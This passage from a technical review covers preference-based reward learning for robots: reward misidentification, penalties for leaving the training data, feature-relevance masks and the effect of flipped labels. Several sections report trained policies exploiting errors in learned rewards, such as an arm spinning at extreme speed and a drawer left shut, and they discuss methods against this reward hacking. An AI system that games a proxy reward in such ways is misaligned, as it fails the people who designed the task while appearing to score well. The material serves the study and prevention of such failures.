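$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

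Tien and colleagues computed the distance between the learned reward and the true reward on both the training trajectories and behaviour from policy training. A distance of 0 means perfect correlation, and 0.707 means none.

| Reward model | On training trajectories | On behaviour from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, perfect teacher | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, stochastic teacher | 0.136 | 0.164 |
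| Smaller network (two layers) | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network (three layers) | 0.210 | 0.707 |

Label errors and a larger network both brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the training data but moved it further away on the policy's behaviour, though the effect of label errors was small. For the larger network, the distances correspond to a correlation between the learned and true rewards of about 0.91 on the training data and zero on the policy's behaviour. The problem caused by hidden features was easier to detect, because the distance was already 0.684 on the training data when the reward model couldn't observe the food.

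Tien and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from the training data by estimating the KL divergence between the policy's observations and actions and those in the data. KL divergence is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. To estimate it, the researchers trained a discriminator, a network that guesses which set an example came from, and added the divergences in both directions. Hiding the food raised the total from 4.7 to 45.7 in Feeding. Switching to the stochastic teacher raised it from 4.7 to 13.2 with irrelevant features present, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. The measure doesn't always follow performance. In Reacher with the largest dataset, label errors slightly reduced the divergence. Even a good policy would differ from training data that includes random behaviour.

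Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found the same gap between held-out accuracy and behaviour when they used a planner instead of a trained policy. At every step, their planner generated 256 variations on the actions of a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, scored each with a learned reward, and acted on an average weighted towards the highest-scoring ones. Putting more weight on the top scores lowered the true return by up to 76%, while held-out accuracy stayed between 75% and 97%. In a task where a robot opens a drawer, a reward model trained on 500 comparisons had 88% held-out accuracy, but its scores for the planner's options had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns.

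The most accurate reward model led to some of the worst behaviour. One of the two researchers labelled 300 drawer pairs without seeing their true returns, and the resulting model reached 97% held-out accuracy. With strong optimization, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the copied policy opened it every time. The researcher had called 55 of the pairs too close to judge. The planner opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when the true return decided every pair, but never when it decided only the other 245. The close pairs therefore seem to have contained information that the planner needed.

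These failures did not always occur. In a window-opening task, optimizing the learned reward improved the true return at every number of comparisons tried. With 2,000 comparisons, the learned reward also became safe to optimize in the drawer task, but not in a plate-sliding task. Bakshi and Bose did not add irrelevant features, so their experiments confirm reward misidentification in general but don't measure how much such features contribute to it.

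### Penalties for leaving the training data

Because the errors appear when a policy leaves the training data, Tien and colleagues penalized it for leaving by subtracting their estimate of the KL divergence from the learned reward. They tried four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10, but none helped, and performance got worse. They had trained the discriminator beforehand and did not update it while the policy learned. The policy could therefore learn behaviour that the discriminator misclassified as training data, exploiting the discriminator's errors as well as those of the learned reward.

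Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, had more success with a different penalty. They start from a reference policy on whose behaviour the learned reward $\hat r$ has a correlation $\rho > 0$ with the true reward. They then maximize

$$J(\pi, \hat r) - \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}.$$

$J$ is the policy's average predicted reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predicted reward under the reference policy. The distributions $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ describe how often the new policy and the reference policy visit each state and action. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $(w-1)^2$ under the reference policy, where $w$ is the new policy's visit frequency for a state and action divided by the reference policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026)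 explains that the formula ties the penalty's strength to $\rho$, so the policy stays closer to the reference when the reward is weakly correlated.

The penalty works because errors in the reward model inflate the predicted improvement only to the extent that the policy shifts towards overrated states. If $e$ is the error and $\bar e$ its average under the reference policy, the predicted improvement exceeds the true one by the average of $(w-1)(e-\bar e)$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of $e$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9 and the new policy visits only states that make up a tenth of the reference policy's visits, each ten times as often. Then $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 3 and the penalty is 0.436 × 3, or about 1.3 standard deviations. A predicted gain larger than that guarantees a true gain. If the new policy visits a state that the reference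 policy never visits, such as an arm spinning at extreme speed, the divergence is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

Laidlaw and colleagues also estimate their divergence with a discriminator, but they retrain it as the policy changes, following an imitation-learning method. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language model training, penalizing differences from a reference policy in the states visited gave better true returns than penalizing differences in actions. Most of the rewards in these tests were written by hand, so the results don't show that the penalty would have fixed the problem in Reacher. The penalty also needs a good reference policy, while the training data of Tien and colleagues ranged from expert to completely random behaviour.

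### Labels on the policy's new behaviour

Another remedy is to ask the teacher about the behaviour that the learned reward produces. A teacher who saw the spinning arm could say that it is worse than reaching the target. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled every pairing of these with each other and with the older trajectories, and trained the reward model and the policy further. After 50 rounds of this, test error was very low but the policies still performed poorly.

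In later experiments on the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose used 250 of 500 comparisons on the planner's behaviour, and the true return under strong optimization rose from 504 to 834. The drawer still stayed shut in 2 of 10 runs. When they also used five reward models and subtracted the standard deviation of their predictions from the average, the return reached 975 and the drawer opened in every run. Such an ensemble is not a reliable safeguard by itself, because models trained on the same labels can share mistakes. In these experiments, the models' disagreement underestimated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

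The loss used to learn from the new labels also matters. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learned a correction to a flawed, hand-written reward. In each round, a simulated teacher compared the current policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy. If the original reward ranked a pair correctly, the loss kept the correction small for both trajectories. If it ranked the pair wrongly, the loss kept the correction small only for the better trajectory, so the model mainly lowered the reward of the worse one. Across four simulated tasks, this method matched or beat all the alternatives tested, including learning a reward from scratch. With the same comparisons but the ordinary preference loss, returns were lower and less stable. Even with the new loss, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually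 made the policy worse in the glucose task.

A good final policy does not prove that the reward model is sound. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained policies and reward models together in HalfCheetah, then froze each reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. When they gave the original policy more training between rounds of labelling, it performed better, but the new policies performed worse. This is probably because a better policy gives the teacher mostly good trajectories to compare, so the reward model learns little about the poor behaviour a new policy starts with. PEBBLE and R2N also train the policy alongside the reward model, so their final returns do not show whether their reward models could train a new policy.

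## Telling the reward model which features matter

Tien and colleagues could remove irrelevant inputs by hand because they knew the true reward. The designer of a real robot usually doesn't know it, but the person answering the comparisons often has some idea of what they care about. In the toy room, that person could say they prefer an outcome because "the floor is clearer", which rules out sound, colour and temperature at once.

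An answer like this can contain far more information than a choice between two clips. In Cheetah-run with 154 random numbers added to the observations, a person who lists the 17 relevant features gives as much information in one answer as a perfect teacher could give in 77 comparisons. A person can also say which of two features matters when the two always rise and fall together in the clips, which no number of comparisons between those clips could reveal.

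### Asking which feature decided the choice

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people not only which of two clips they preferred but also which feature was most responsible for their preference. The clips showed a simulated car whose reward was a weighted sum of seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. They assumed that people tend to name the feature whose weight, multiplied by its difference between the two clips, is largest. If speed has a weight of 2 and differs by 1, while distance has a weight of 1 and differs by 3, a person is more likely to name distance. Each answer therefore provides information about the relative sizes of the weights.

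Ten students trained one car with 20 ordinary comparisons and another with 20 comparisons that included the feature question. In new traffic situations, they preferred the second car's driving 74% of the time. In simulations, letting people answer "I don't know" when several features contributed about equally also helped.

### Pragmatic Feature Preferences

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people for more detail than which of two options they prefer. Their main experiment uses mushrooms with six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. A full query has three parts.

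1. Do you prefer mushroom A or mushroom B?
2. For each feature, do you prefer A's value or B's?
3. Which features were important for your choice?

The reward is a weighted sum of the six features. The loss uses the Bradley-Terry formula for both the overall choice and the feature-by-feature choices, and gives the two equal weight. The answer to the last question provides additional training pairs, on the assumption that any feature the person leaves out is irrelevant to that choice.

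Suppose a person prefers a tall green mushroom to a short red one and mentions only colour. The learner swaps the heights to create a second labelled pair, in which a short green mushroom is preferred to a tall red one. If the model's weight on height is zero, the two pairs push it equally in opposite directions, so it stays at zero. Both pairs push the weight on colour in the same direction. Chance patterns in height therefore cancel within each comparison and its swapped copy, whereas an ordinary learner needs many comparisons for them to average out.

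The benefit depends on how many features the person leaves out. With $m$ unmentioned features, the learner can swap any combination of them, which turns one comparison into as many as $2^m$ pairs. If one of the six features matters, the learner gets up to 32 pairs, and the other five weights stay near zero. If three matter, it gets up to 8 pairs. If all six matter, it has nothing to swap, and its only extra information is the feature-by-feature answers.

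Peng and colleagues tested rewards with one, three and six relevant features, using simulated answers without errors. They measured the probability of the truly best mushroom under the learned reward, averaged over five training runs. In all three cases, the full method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning to reach an accurate reward, and its advantage was largest when few features mattered. They published the results as learning curves and gave no figure for the accuracy gained per comparison. They also report that the descriptions helped in all three cases, which is puzzling for the reward with six relevant features. They drew the weights from a set that included zero, so some of the six features may not have mattered, which could explain the result.

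The method also beat ordinary comparisons in a flight-booking task with eight features. People had described the preferences, such as wanting few stops, in their own words, and GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online, 12 for each type of query, and had each answer 30 mushroom queries. The results resembled the simulation's, and the advantage was again largest for rewards that depended on few features. However, the researchers gave participants the reward functions to apply, so the study shows that people can report which features a written rule uses, but not that they can identify what drives their own preferences.

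People may leave out a feature because it mattered only a little. The swapped pair can still have the right label, but training on it pushes the feature's weight towards zero. If people regularly mention only their main reason, the model will give their other reasons too little weight, and collecting more such answers won't correct this.

### Using reasons to rule out other features

Naming the relevant feature may not be enough if the model can still use a correlated one. Hwang and colleagues tested this in their experiments with coloured cubes, where colour predicted every label but only size mattered. They gave the model a written reason, "the cube is larger", with each preference.

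Their method, ReCouPLe, converts the reason into a vector with a language model and each clip into a vector with a trainable network. It splits the clip's vector into a part along the reason's vector and a remainder. One term of the loss requires the part along the reason's vector to predict the preference. In the stricter version, another term requires the remainder to give both clips the same reward.

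Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on two tasks together, with the colours reversed between them. When they swapped the colours in the picking task, accuracy was 60% without reasons and 82% with the strict version of ReCouPLe. A simpler method, adapted from Peng and colleagues but without the swapped pairs, reached only 62%. It rewarded agreement with the reason but didn't stop the model from using other features. Removing ReCouPLe's constraint on the remainder lowered its average accuracy after the colour swap from 87% to 73%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on stopping the model from using other features.

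### Relevance masks and the invariance loss

A language model can sometimes provide this information, so that a person doesn't have to go through the features. In *Masked IRL*, Minyoung Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used one to mark the irrelevant parts of a robot's observation. (Minjune Hwang, who worked on the cube experiments, is a different researcher.) Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fits a reward to demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person doing the task. Masked IRL learns from demonstrations paired with written instructions, not from pairwise preferences.

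In the experiments, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Each observation has 19 numbers: three for the hand's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. GPT-4o receives an instruction and a description of these numbers, and returns a relevance mask, a list with $m_j = 1$ for each relevant number and $m_j = 0$ for each irrelevant one. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop.

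The learner could simply set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but an error in the mask would then hide relevant information from the reward model. Masked IRL leaves all the inputs in place and adds an invariance loss, which penalizes the model if its prediction changes when an irrelevant number does:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(1-m_j)\,\big|\hat r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - \hat r(s \mid \ell)\big|.$$

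Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $s$ is an observation from a demonstration, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same observation with a random number between 0 and 1 added to feature $j$. The average is over demonstrations. The full loss is the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations plus $\lambda L_{\text{mask}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In a linear model, adding a random number $\varepsilon$ to feature $j$ changes the predicted reward by $w_j\varepsilon$, which has an average size of $|w_j|/2$. The invariance loss is then an l1 penalty that, unlike an ordinary one, shrinks only the weights of the features marked irrelevant.

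Masked IRL ranked pairs of unseen trajectories up to 15% more accurately than a model that received the instruction as an input but had no mask, and that model needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. On a real robot, the average gap between the true reward of the chosen trajectory and the best available reward was 45% smaller with masks written by GPT-4o than without a mask, and 59% smaller with perfect masks.

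Setting the irrelevant inputs to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The invariance loss handled the same errors better. In a test with clear instructions about one object at a time, GPT-4o's masks kept every relevant input, but 21% of the inputs they kept were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", 47% of the kept inputs were irrelevant, and the masks left out 9% of the relevant ones. Having GPT-5 clarify each instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path reduced the irrelevant share of the kept inputs to 30%, but it didn't reduce the share of relevant inputs left out, which was 12%.

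### Using a mask with pairwise preferences

The invariance loss needs only a mask, observations and a reward model, not demonstrations, so a learner could add it to the cross-entropy loss for preferences and compute it on any stored step without querying the teacher. It could also help with correlated features. In the toy room, the learner would compute the loss by changing the sound level while leaving the toys where they are, a combination that may never occur in the clips. The Masked IRL experiments didn't test this use, so we can't infer from the factor of 4.7 how many comparisons a mask would save.

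A mask for the reward model also doesn't remove irrelevant inputs from the policy, and those inputs accounted for much of the loss in Cheetah-run. Applying the same mask to the policy could remove features that it needs but that don't affect the reward. In Reacher, for instance, the reward doesn't depend on the arm's joint angles, but the policy needs them to move the arm.

### What a correct mask saves and a wrong one costs

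For example, a linear reward might have 20 features, of which only two matter. The true score difference between two segments is $2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, and the 20 feature differences are independent with a standard deviation of 1. A correct mask reduces the number of weights the learner has to estimate from 20 to two.

Now suppose that the mask wrongly removes the second feature and all 18 irrelevant ones. The learner can then rank segments only by $\Delta_1$. The correlation between $\Delta_1$ and the true score difference is $2/\sqrt 5 \approx 0.894$, so the two disagree about which segment is better with probability

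$$\frac{\arccos(0.894)}{\pi} \approx 0.148.$$

This probability doesn't depend on the number of comparisons. The table shows the approximate share of new pairs that each model would rank wrongly. These estimates come from the large-sample formula for logistic regression, with a teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry model.

| Mask | Weights to estimate | Wrong after 200 comparisons | Wrong after 2,000 comparisons |
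|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 11% | 4% |
| Correct | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| Removes one relevant feature | 1 | 15% | 15% |

With a correct mask, the model is more accurate after 200 comparisons than the unmasked model is after 2,000, but a wrong mask already makes it less accurate than the unmasked model after 200. Keeping a few irrelevant features in the mask does much less harm, because each one only adds a weight that more comparisons can bring close to zero.

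In this example, held-out accuracy would stop improving well below the best possible value. That would show that something was wrong but not what caused it, because a teacher who sometimes gives wrong labels also limits accuracy. The error is harder to notice if a remaining feature correlates with the missing one. The model can then use that feature as a substitute and predict the labels well until the policy breaks the correlation.

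With the invariance loss, such an error can in principle be corrected, because the relevant feature is still among the inputs. The labels eventually outweigh the mask if $\lambda$ shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but if $\lambda$ stays fixed relative to the average loss per comparison, a weakly relevant feature can still have no effect on the learned reward, however many labels are collected.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, let comparisons overrule a language model's opinion about which features matter. They ask GPT-5.2 ten times whether each feature is relevant. If most answers are no, the learner starts with a belief that the feature's weight is close to zero, and this belief is stronger when more answers agree. Each comparison then updates the belief. Being able to overrule GPT-5.2 is useful because they prompt it to label doubtful features irrelevant,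 which makes it more likely to dismiss a feature that matters, the more harmful kind of error.

Their learner starts with ten demonstrations and then asks for preferences. If the person seems to have neglected a relevant feature, the learner also discards what the demonstrations suggest about that feature. In two simulated tasks with eight features each, four of them irrelevant, the chosen trajectories earned 13% more reward than with standard preference learning after five comparisons, and 11% more after ten. Using only the information about irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, so part of the gain comes from correcting the demonstrations.

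### Features that matter only in some situations

A fixed mask can't capture changes in a feature's relevance. A robot's distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is cold. If the mask removes the distance, the robot may pass too close to a hot stove. If the mask keeps it, the reward model has to learn from comparisons when the distance matters.

People's explanations can be misleading in the same way. Someone who compares two clips with a cold stove won't mention the distance to it, and a learner that generalized from this would ignore the distance to hot stoves too. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only values that appear in the pair being compared, so each answer applies only to that situation. But a linear reward with one fixed weight per feature still can't weight distance differently for hot and cold stoves.

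Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, use a separate kind of question to handle features whose relevance changes. A person sees two states and says whether the robot respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove, better in one of them or equally in both. A small network learns from these answers to adjust the feature according to the rest of the state. Ideally, the adjusted distance is the same everywhere when the stove is cold. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted features.

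In simulated tasks, this method matched the accuracy of the alternatives with as few as a tenth of the preference comparisons. That figure excludes the 100 to 300 questions each method used beforehand to learn its features, so the saving is most useful when the robot can reuse the adjusted features for several tasks or people. The method sometimes failed to learn that a feature was irrelevant, for example when the stove was off or the cup was empty, because randomly chosen questions covered those situations poorly.

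In a study with 12 people, ratings of the adjusted features rose with the number of answers but levelled off between 50 and 100 answers per feature. Six participants had similar views on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, while the other six described five variations. A language model that guesses what a typical person cares about would therefore get some of these people's preferences wrong.

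The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) also lists Freeform Preference Learning, in which people compare behaviour under a criterion written in ordinary language. The criterion specifies for the learner what each comparison is about, so a person can judge safety and speed separately.

### Feature questions or more comparisons

According to the theoretical rates for Cheetah-run, a list of the 17 relevant features could replace about 900 of 1,000 comparisons. At 3 to 5 seconds each, those 900 comparisons would take a person 45 to 75 minutes. In the same time, the person could spend 16 to 26 seconds on each of the 171 features. Asking about every feature in every comparison would take far longer, because the remaining 100 comparisons would require 17,100 additional answers.

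This calculation assumes that people understand the features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also asks people about a few features at a time, and notes that such questions are particularly useful when the features are interpretable. Anyone could judge the toy room's features, but few people could say whether a particular joint's speed should affect the reward.

In the mushroom study, people who answered feature-by-feature questions took longer and found the task more frustrating than those who gave only overall preferences. Peng and colleagues found no significant increase in time or frustration for people who also described the important features. But those people answered the same questions plus one more, so their task probably took at least as much effort. With only 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

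Feature questions may also make the comparisons more reliable. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated how consistently people chose the better clip. Their estimates imply that when two clips' scores differ by 1, people choose the better one 83% of the time with ordinary comparisons and more than 99% of the time with feature questions. Part of this improvement probably came from the choice of clips, since the method with feature questions selected pairs that differed in only a few features.

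Merker and colleagues found that telling people which feature to focus on reduced their reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The 12 participants also taught the robot a better reward in ten comparisons. However, the researchers had told them what the robot should care about and had given the system the correct list of neglected features. In simulations with one neglected feature, focusing on it helped at first but hurt later, because the answers didn't show how to weigh it against the others.

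When an irrelevant feature correlates with the reward, a small set of comparisons with reasons can train a more accurate reward model than a much larger set without them. With the swapped cube colours, Hwang and colleagues reached 73% accuracy in the picking task from 200 comparisons per task with reasons, and 69% from 2,000 without them. In the placing task, the figures were 75% and 77%. Giving reasons for only some comparisons can work nearly as well as giving them for all. With 1,000 comparisons per task and reasons for a quarter of them, accuracy was 78% for picking and 94% for placing, compared with 82% and 94% when every comparison had a reason. A program generated the reasons, which were always correct, so the experiments don't show how much people's mistaken or incomplete reasons would reduce the benefit.

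## What wrong preference labels do to a reward model

People get some comparisons wrong, for example by pressing the wrong key or missing a stumble in a clip. The simplest case to analyse is a teacher who makes such mistakes equally often on every pair. With enough labels these mistakes average out, but each label gives less information, and a neural network trained on few labels can learn the mistakes along with the preferences.

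### How random flips change the preferences

Suppose that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ with probability $p$ but records the opposite of every preference with probability $\epsilon$. The probability that the label favours $\sigma^1$ is then

$$q = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p) = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,p.$$

If the teacher flips 10% of labels, a 99% preference becomes 89.2% and a 60% preference becomes 58%. If $\epsilon$ is below one half, $q$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is. With unlimited labels for a pair, most of them therefore favour the better segment even if the teacher flips 40% of them, but at 50% the labels contain no information.

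Flipping labels at random pulls every preference probability towards one half, and it moves the most confident preferences furthest. A Bradley-Terry model turns a preference probability $q$ into a score difference of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Flipping 10% of labels reduces this difference from 4.60 to 2.11 for a 99% preference, but only from 0.41 to 0.32 for a 60% preference.

This uneven shrinking can put two segments in the wrong order if the teacher never compares them directly. Suppose segments A, B, C and D have total true rewards of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and a teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry model flips 10% of the labels and compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D. Even with unlimited labels, the reward model scores A 2.05 above D, B 1.12 above C, and C 1.12 above D. B therefore scores 2.24 above D, which wrongly ranks it above A. The problem disappears if the teacher compares every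 pair equally often, because the fitted model then ranks segments by their number of wins, and flips don't change that ranking on average.

If $\epsilon$ is known, the learner can also correct the scores by using $\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)P$ as the predicted probability in its loss. Christiano and colleagues used $0.9P + 0.05$, which is this correction with $\epsilon = 0.05$, since a person who answers at random 10% of the time is wrong in half of those cases.

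### How much information each label keeps

The correction doesn't recover the information lost to flipped labels. Suppose the teacher prefers the better of two similar segments 55% of the time, a lead of 5 percentage points over chance. After $n$ comparisons, the share of labels favoring that segment has a standard error of about $50/\sqrt n$ points, so it takes 100 comparisons to reduce the standard error to the size of the lead. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the lead shrinks to 3 points, and it takes 278 comparisons to reduce the standard error to that size.

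Flipping each label with probability $\epsilon$ multiplies the lead by $1-2\epsilon$ but leaves the chance variation almost unchanged. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the ratio of chance variation to lead, so near $p = 1/2$ each comparison provides only $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ as much information as it would without flips.

| Labels flipped | Highest possible $q$ | Largest score difference | Information kept near $p = 1/2$ | Comparisons worth 1,000 without flips |
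|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 0.64 | 1,563 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.39 | 0.36 | 2,778 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.16 | 6,250 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.04 | 25,000 |

Flipped labels remove a larger share of the information from pairs with a clear preference. The fraction that remains is $(1-2\epsilon)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$, where $p$ is the probability of the preference without flips and $q$ is the probability with them. For a 95% preference with 10% flips, this is about 0.25. A surprising label would normally suggest that the two segments are closer than the model predicted, but with flips it may just be an error.

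### How a network memorizes wrong labels

The learner usually gets one label per pair, so it can average out mistakes only across similar pairs. If similar pairs have the same correct answer and 10% of labels are flipped, a model that copies the label of the most similar training pair is wrong on 10% of new pairs. A model that takes the majority label of nine similar pairs is wrong on only 0.1%. The majority is wrong 2% of the time when 20% of labels are flipped, and 27% of the time when 40% are. A learner with a few hundred labels may not have nine similar pairs for most questions.

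Training also pushes a flexible network to fit wrong labels. If ten pairs look identical to the model and one has the wrong label, the loss is smallest when the model gives the better segment a probability of 0.9 in all ten. At that point, the wrong label pushes its pair's prediction with a strength of 0.9, while each correct label pushes with a strength of 0.1. A network that can distinguish the mislabeled pair by some small detail, such as one joint angle, can lower its loss further by reversing that prediction. The detail then affects the scores of new segments.

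*RIME* cites evidence that deep networks first learn patterns that generalize and only later overfit to wrong labels, so training longer on the same labels makes this overfitting more likely. PEBBLE keeps every label it collects, so it trains on early wrong labels again in later sessions.

Label errors distort accuracy figures. With 10% of labels flipped, the true reward agrees with only about 90% of them, so training accuracy well above 90% is a sign of memorization. On held-out labels flipped at the same rate $\epsilon$, a model that ranks a share $a$ of the pairs correctly agrees with $\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)a$ of the labels. A perfect model therefore scores 90%, and one that ranks 80% of the pairs correctly scores 74%, so the test understates the 20-point difference between them as 16 points.

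Errors in the reward model reach the policy through the critic. *RIME* reports that when 30% of the labels are wrong in Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, performance drops sharply as the agent switches from the initial novelty phase to the learned reward. PEBBLE keeps the policy from the novelty phase but starts with a new critic. That critic learns from the flawed rewards, and its poor estimates can undo what the policy has already learned.

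### Results with B-Pref's teachers

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, on two locomotion tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They ran every setting ten times and divided each return (or success rate, for the arm) by the result of training on the true reward. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers, but often performed poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. The mistaken teacher flips only 10% of its labels, which would remove about a third of the information in close comparisons, so memorization may account for some of the poor performance.

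The indifferent and skipping teachers were more useful than the perfect one on harder tasks such as Quadruped-walk. The perfect teacher picks a winner even when two segments differ only slightly. A tie can be a more useful label for such a pair because it indicates that the difference is small.

Close pairs are also the ones PEBBLE tends to select for labeling. When Lee and colleagues gave it 2,000 comparisons from the indifferent teacher on the quadruped, selecting uncertain pairs produced more ties and higher returns than other selection rules. The same rule probably raises the share of wrong labels from a stochastic teacher, because that teacher's errors fall mostly on close pairs.

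Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces the labels 0 and 1 with 0.05 and 0.95. It helped only marginally with the mistaken teacher and 500 comparisons on the walker. This may be because smoothing barely reduces the gradient from a wrong label. If the model gives the better segment a probability of 0.99 and the label is wrong, the gradient with respect to the logit has a magnitude of 0.99. Smoothing reduces this only to 0.94, but correcting the predicted probability to $0.9P + 0.05$ reduces it to 0.15. The weak result for smoothing therefore doesn't show that the correction would fail.

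### Newer tests with flipped labels

Later experiments show that some methods tolerate more than 10% flips. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested FB-PbRL, which learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour instead of collecting more during training. It first learns a compact description of behaviour without rewards, then uses preferences to find a direction in that description and refine it. On four quadruped tasks with 2,000 comparisons, its performance declined gradually up to 20% flips and stayed above that of the other preference-based methods. On the walker, its performance was largely stable until it dropped noticeably at 20%.

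The information factor makes this plausible. With 20% of labels flipped, 2,000 close comparisons carry about as much information as 720 correctly labeled ones. In a separate quadruped test, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered FB-PbRL's performance by only about 10%. When the flip rate approached 50%, all the preference-based methods tested on the quadruped performed worse, and FB-PbRL lost much of its advantage.

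In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) flipped 10%, 20% and 40% of the human labels in recorded control datasets with 100 to 500 comparisons each. On some datasets, flipping 20% of the labels cut individual methods' returns by up to 73%. Their own method, SARA, discards the pairings and rewards behaviour that resembles the preferred segments as a group, so one wrong label has less influence. SARA stayed stable up to 20%, but every method got worse at 40%.

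*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models for text can keep most of their accuracy even when 30% of the training labels are flipped. The flips moved the models' predicted probabilities towards one half, as the flip formula predicts. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of compared responses, this reduced the calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model trained without flips had been overconfident.

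### A scaling study with a third of the labels altered

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the benefit of a reward model for text grows with the number of comparisons, $M$. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward, labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses with it, and trained smaller models on the labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they then selected the response with the highest predicted reward from up to 8,192 candidates and measured its true reward.

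The reward model was trained on two versions of the labels, with the same starting weights and the same pairs in the same order. In the first version, the label always favored the better response. In the second, the labels were sampled from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them, so the errors were those of a stochastic teacher rather than uniform flips.

With both kinds of labels, the largest gain in true reward grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, but the fit was looser with altered labels. The share of variation that the formula explained ($R^2$) fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With altered labels, $\log M$ fitted the smaller model's results about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ did. Aouad and colleagues suggest that it takes more comparisons for the errors to average out and the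 predicted trend to show clearly.

$R^2$ measures how closely the results follow a curve, not how high the curve is, so the fit can be good even if the wrong labels reduced the gain. We can estimate the loss by treating the altered labels as uniform flips, which would leave 11% of the information, so 300,000 comparisons would be as informative as about 32,000 correctly labeled ones. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, it falls by only 9% with 300,000 comparisons and by 19% with 600. The true loss is probably smaller, since most of the altered labels concern responses of similar quality.

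Two other features of the study limit how far its results apply to robot control. Aouad and colleagues trained on each comparison only once, which left little opportunity to memorize labels. The true reward also came from a model that applies one standard consistently, which people may not do.

### How often human labels are wrong

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, compared contractors' labels for clips of about 1.7 seconds with the game score and found mistake rates of 5% to 10%. These mistakes had a minor effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration. The researchers had only a few thousand pairs to train on, so they also took measures against overfitting, such as adding random noise to the reward model's input.

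Rajaram and colleagues cite higher estimates, with realistic error rates of 5% to 38% and a disagreement rate of about 25% between people who label the same pairs. We can convert disagreement to error if we assume that every pair has one correct answer and that two people each get it wrong independently with probability $\epsilon$. They then disagree with probability $D = 2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, so a disagreement rate of 25% corresponds to an error rate of about 15%. The information factor $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ equals $1-2D$, so labels with 25% disagreement keep half of their information on close pairs.

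Human labels already contain these errors before researchers flip any, so the condition without added flips in the SARA experiments probably contained some wrong labels. If 15% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to 29%.

Some published estimates of the share of wrong labels are too high to be rates of random error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) counts the samples that its analysis flags and estimates that 3.58% of labels are wrong in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, and 47.77% in SHP. If 47.77% of SHP's labels were random flips, even a perfect reward model would agree with only about 52% of held-out labels. The reward models trained on SHP in the tests of the l1 penalty did clearly better than that. Many of the flagged labels must therefore be correct or follow a pattern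 that a reward model can learn.

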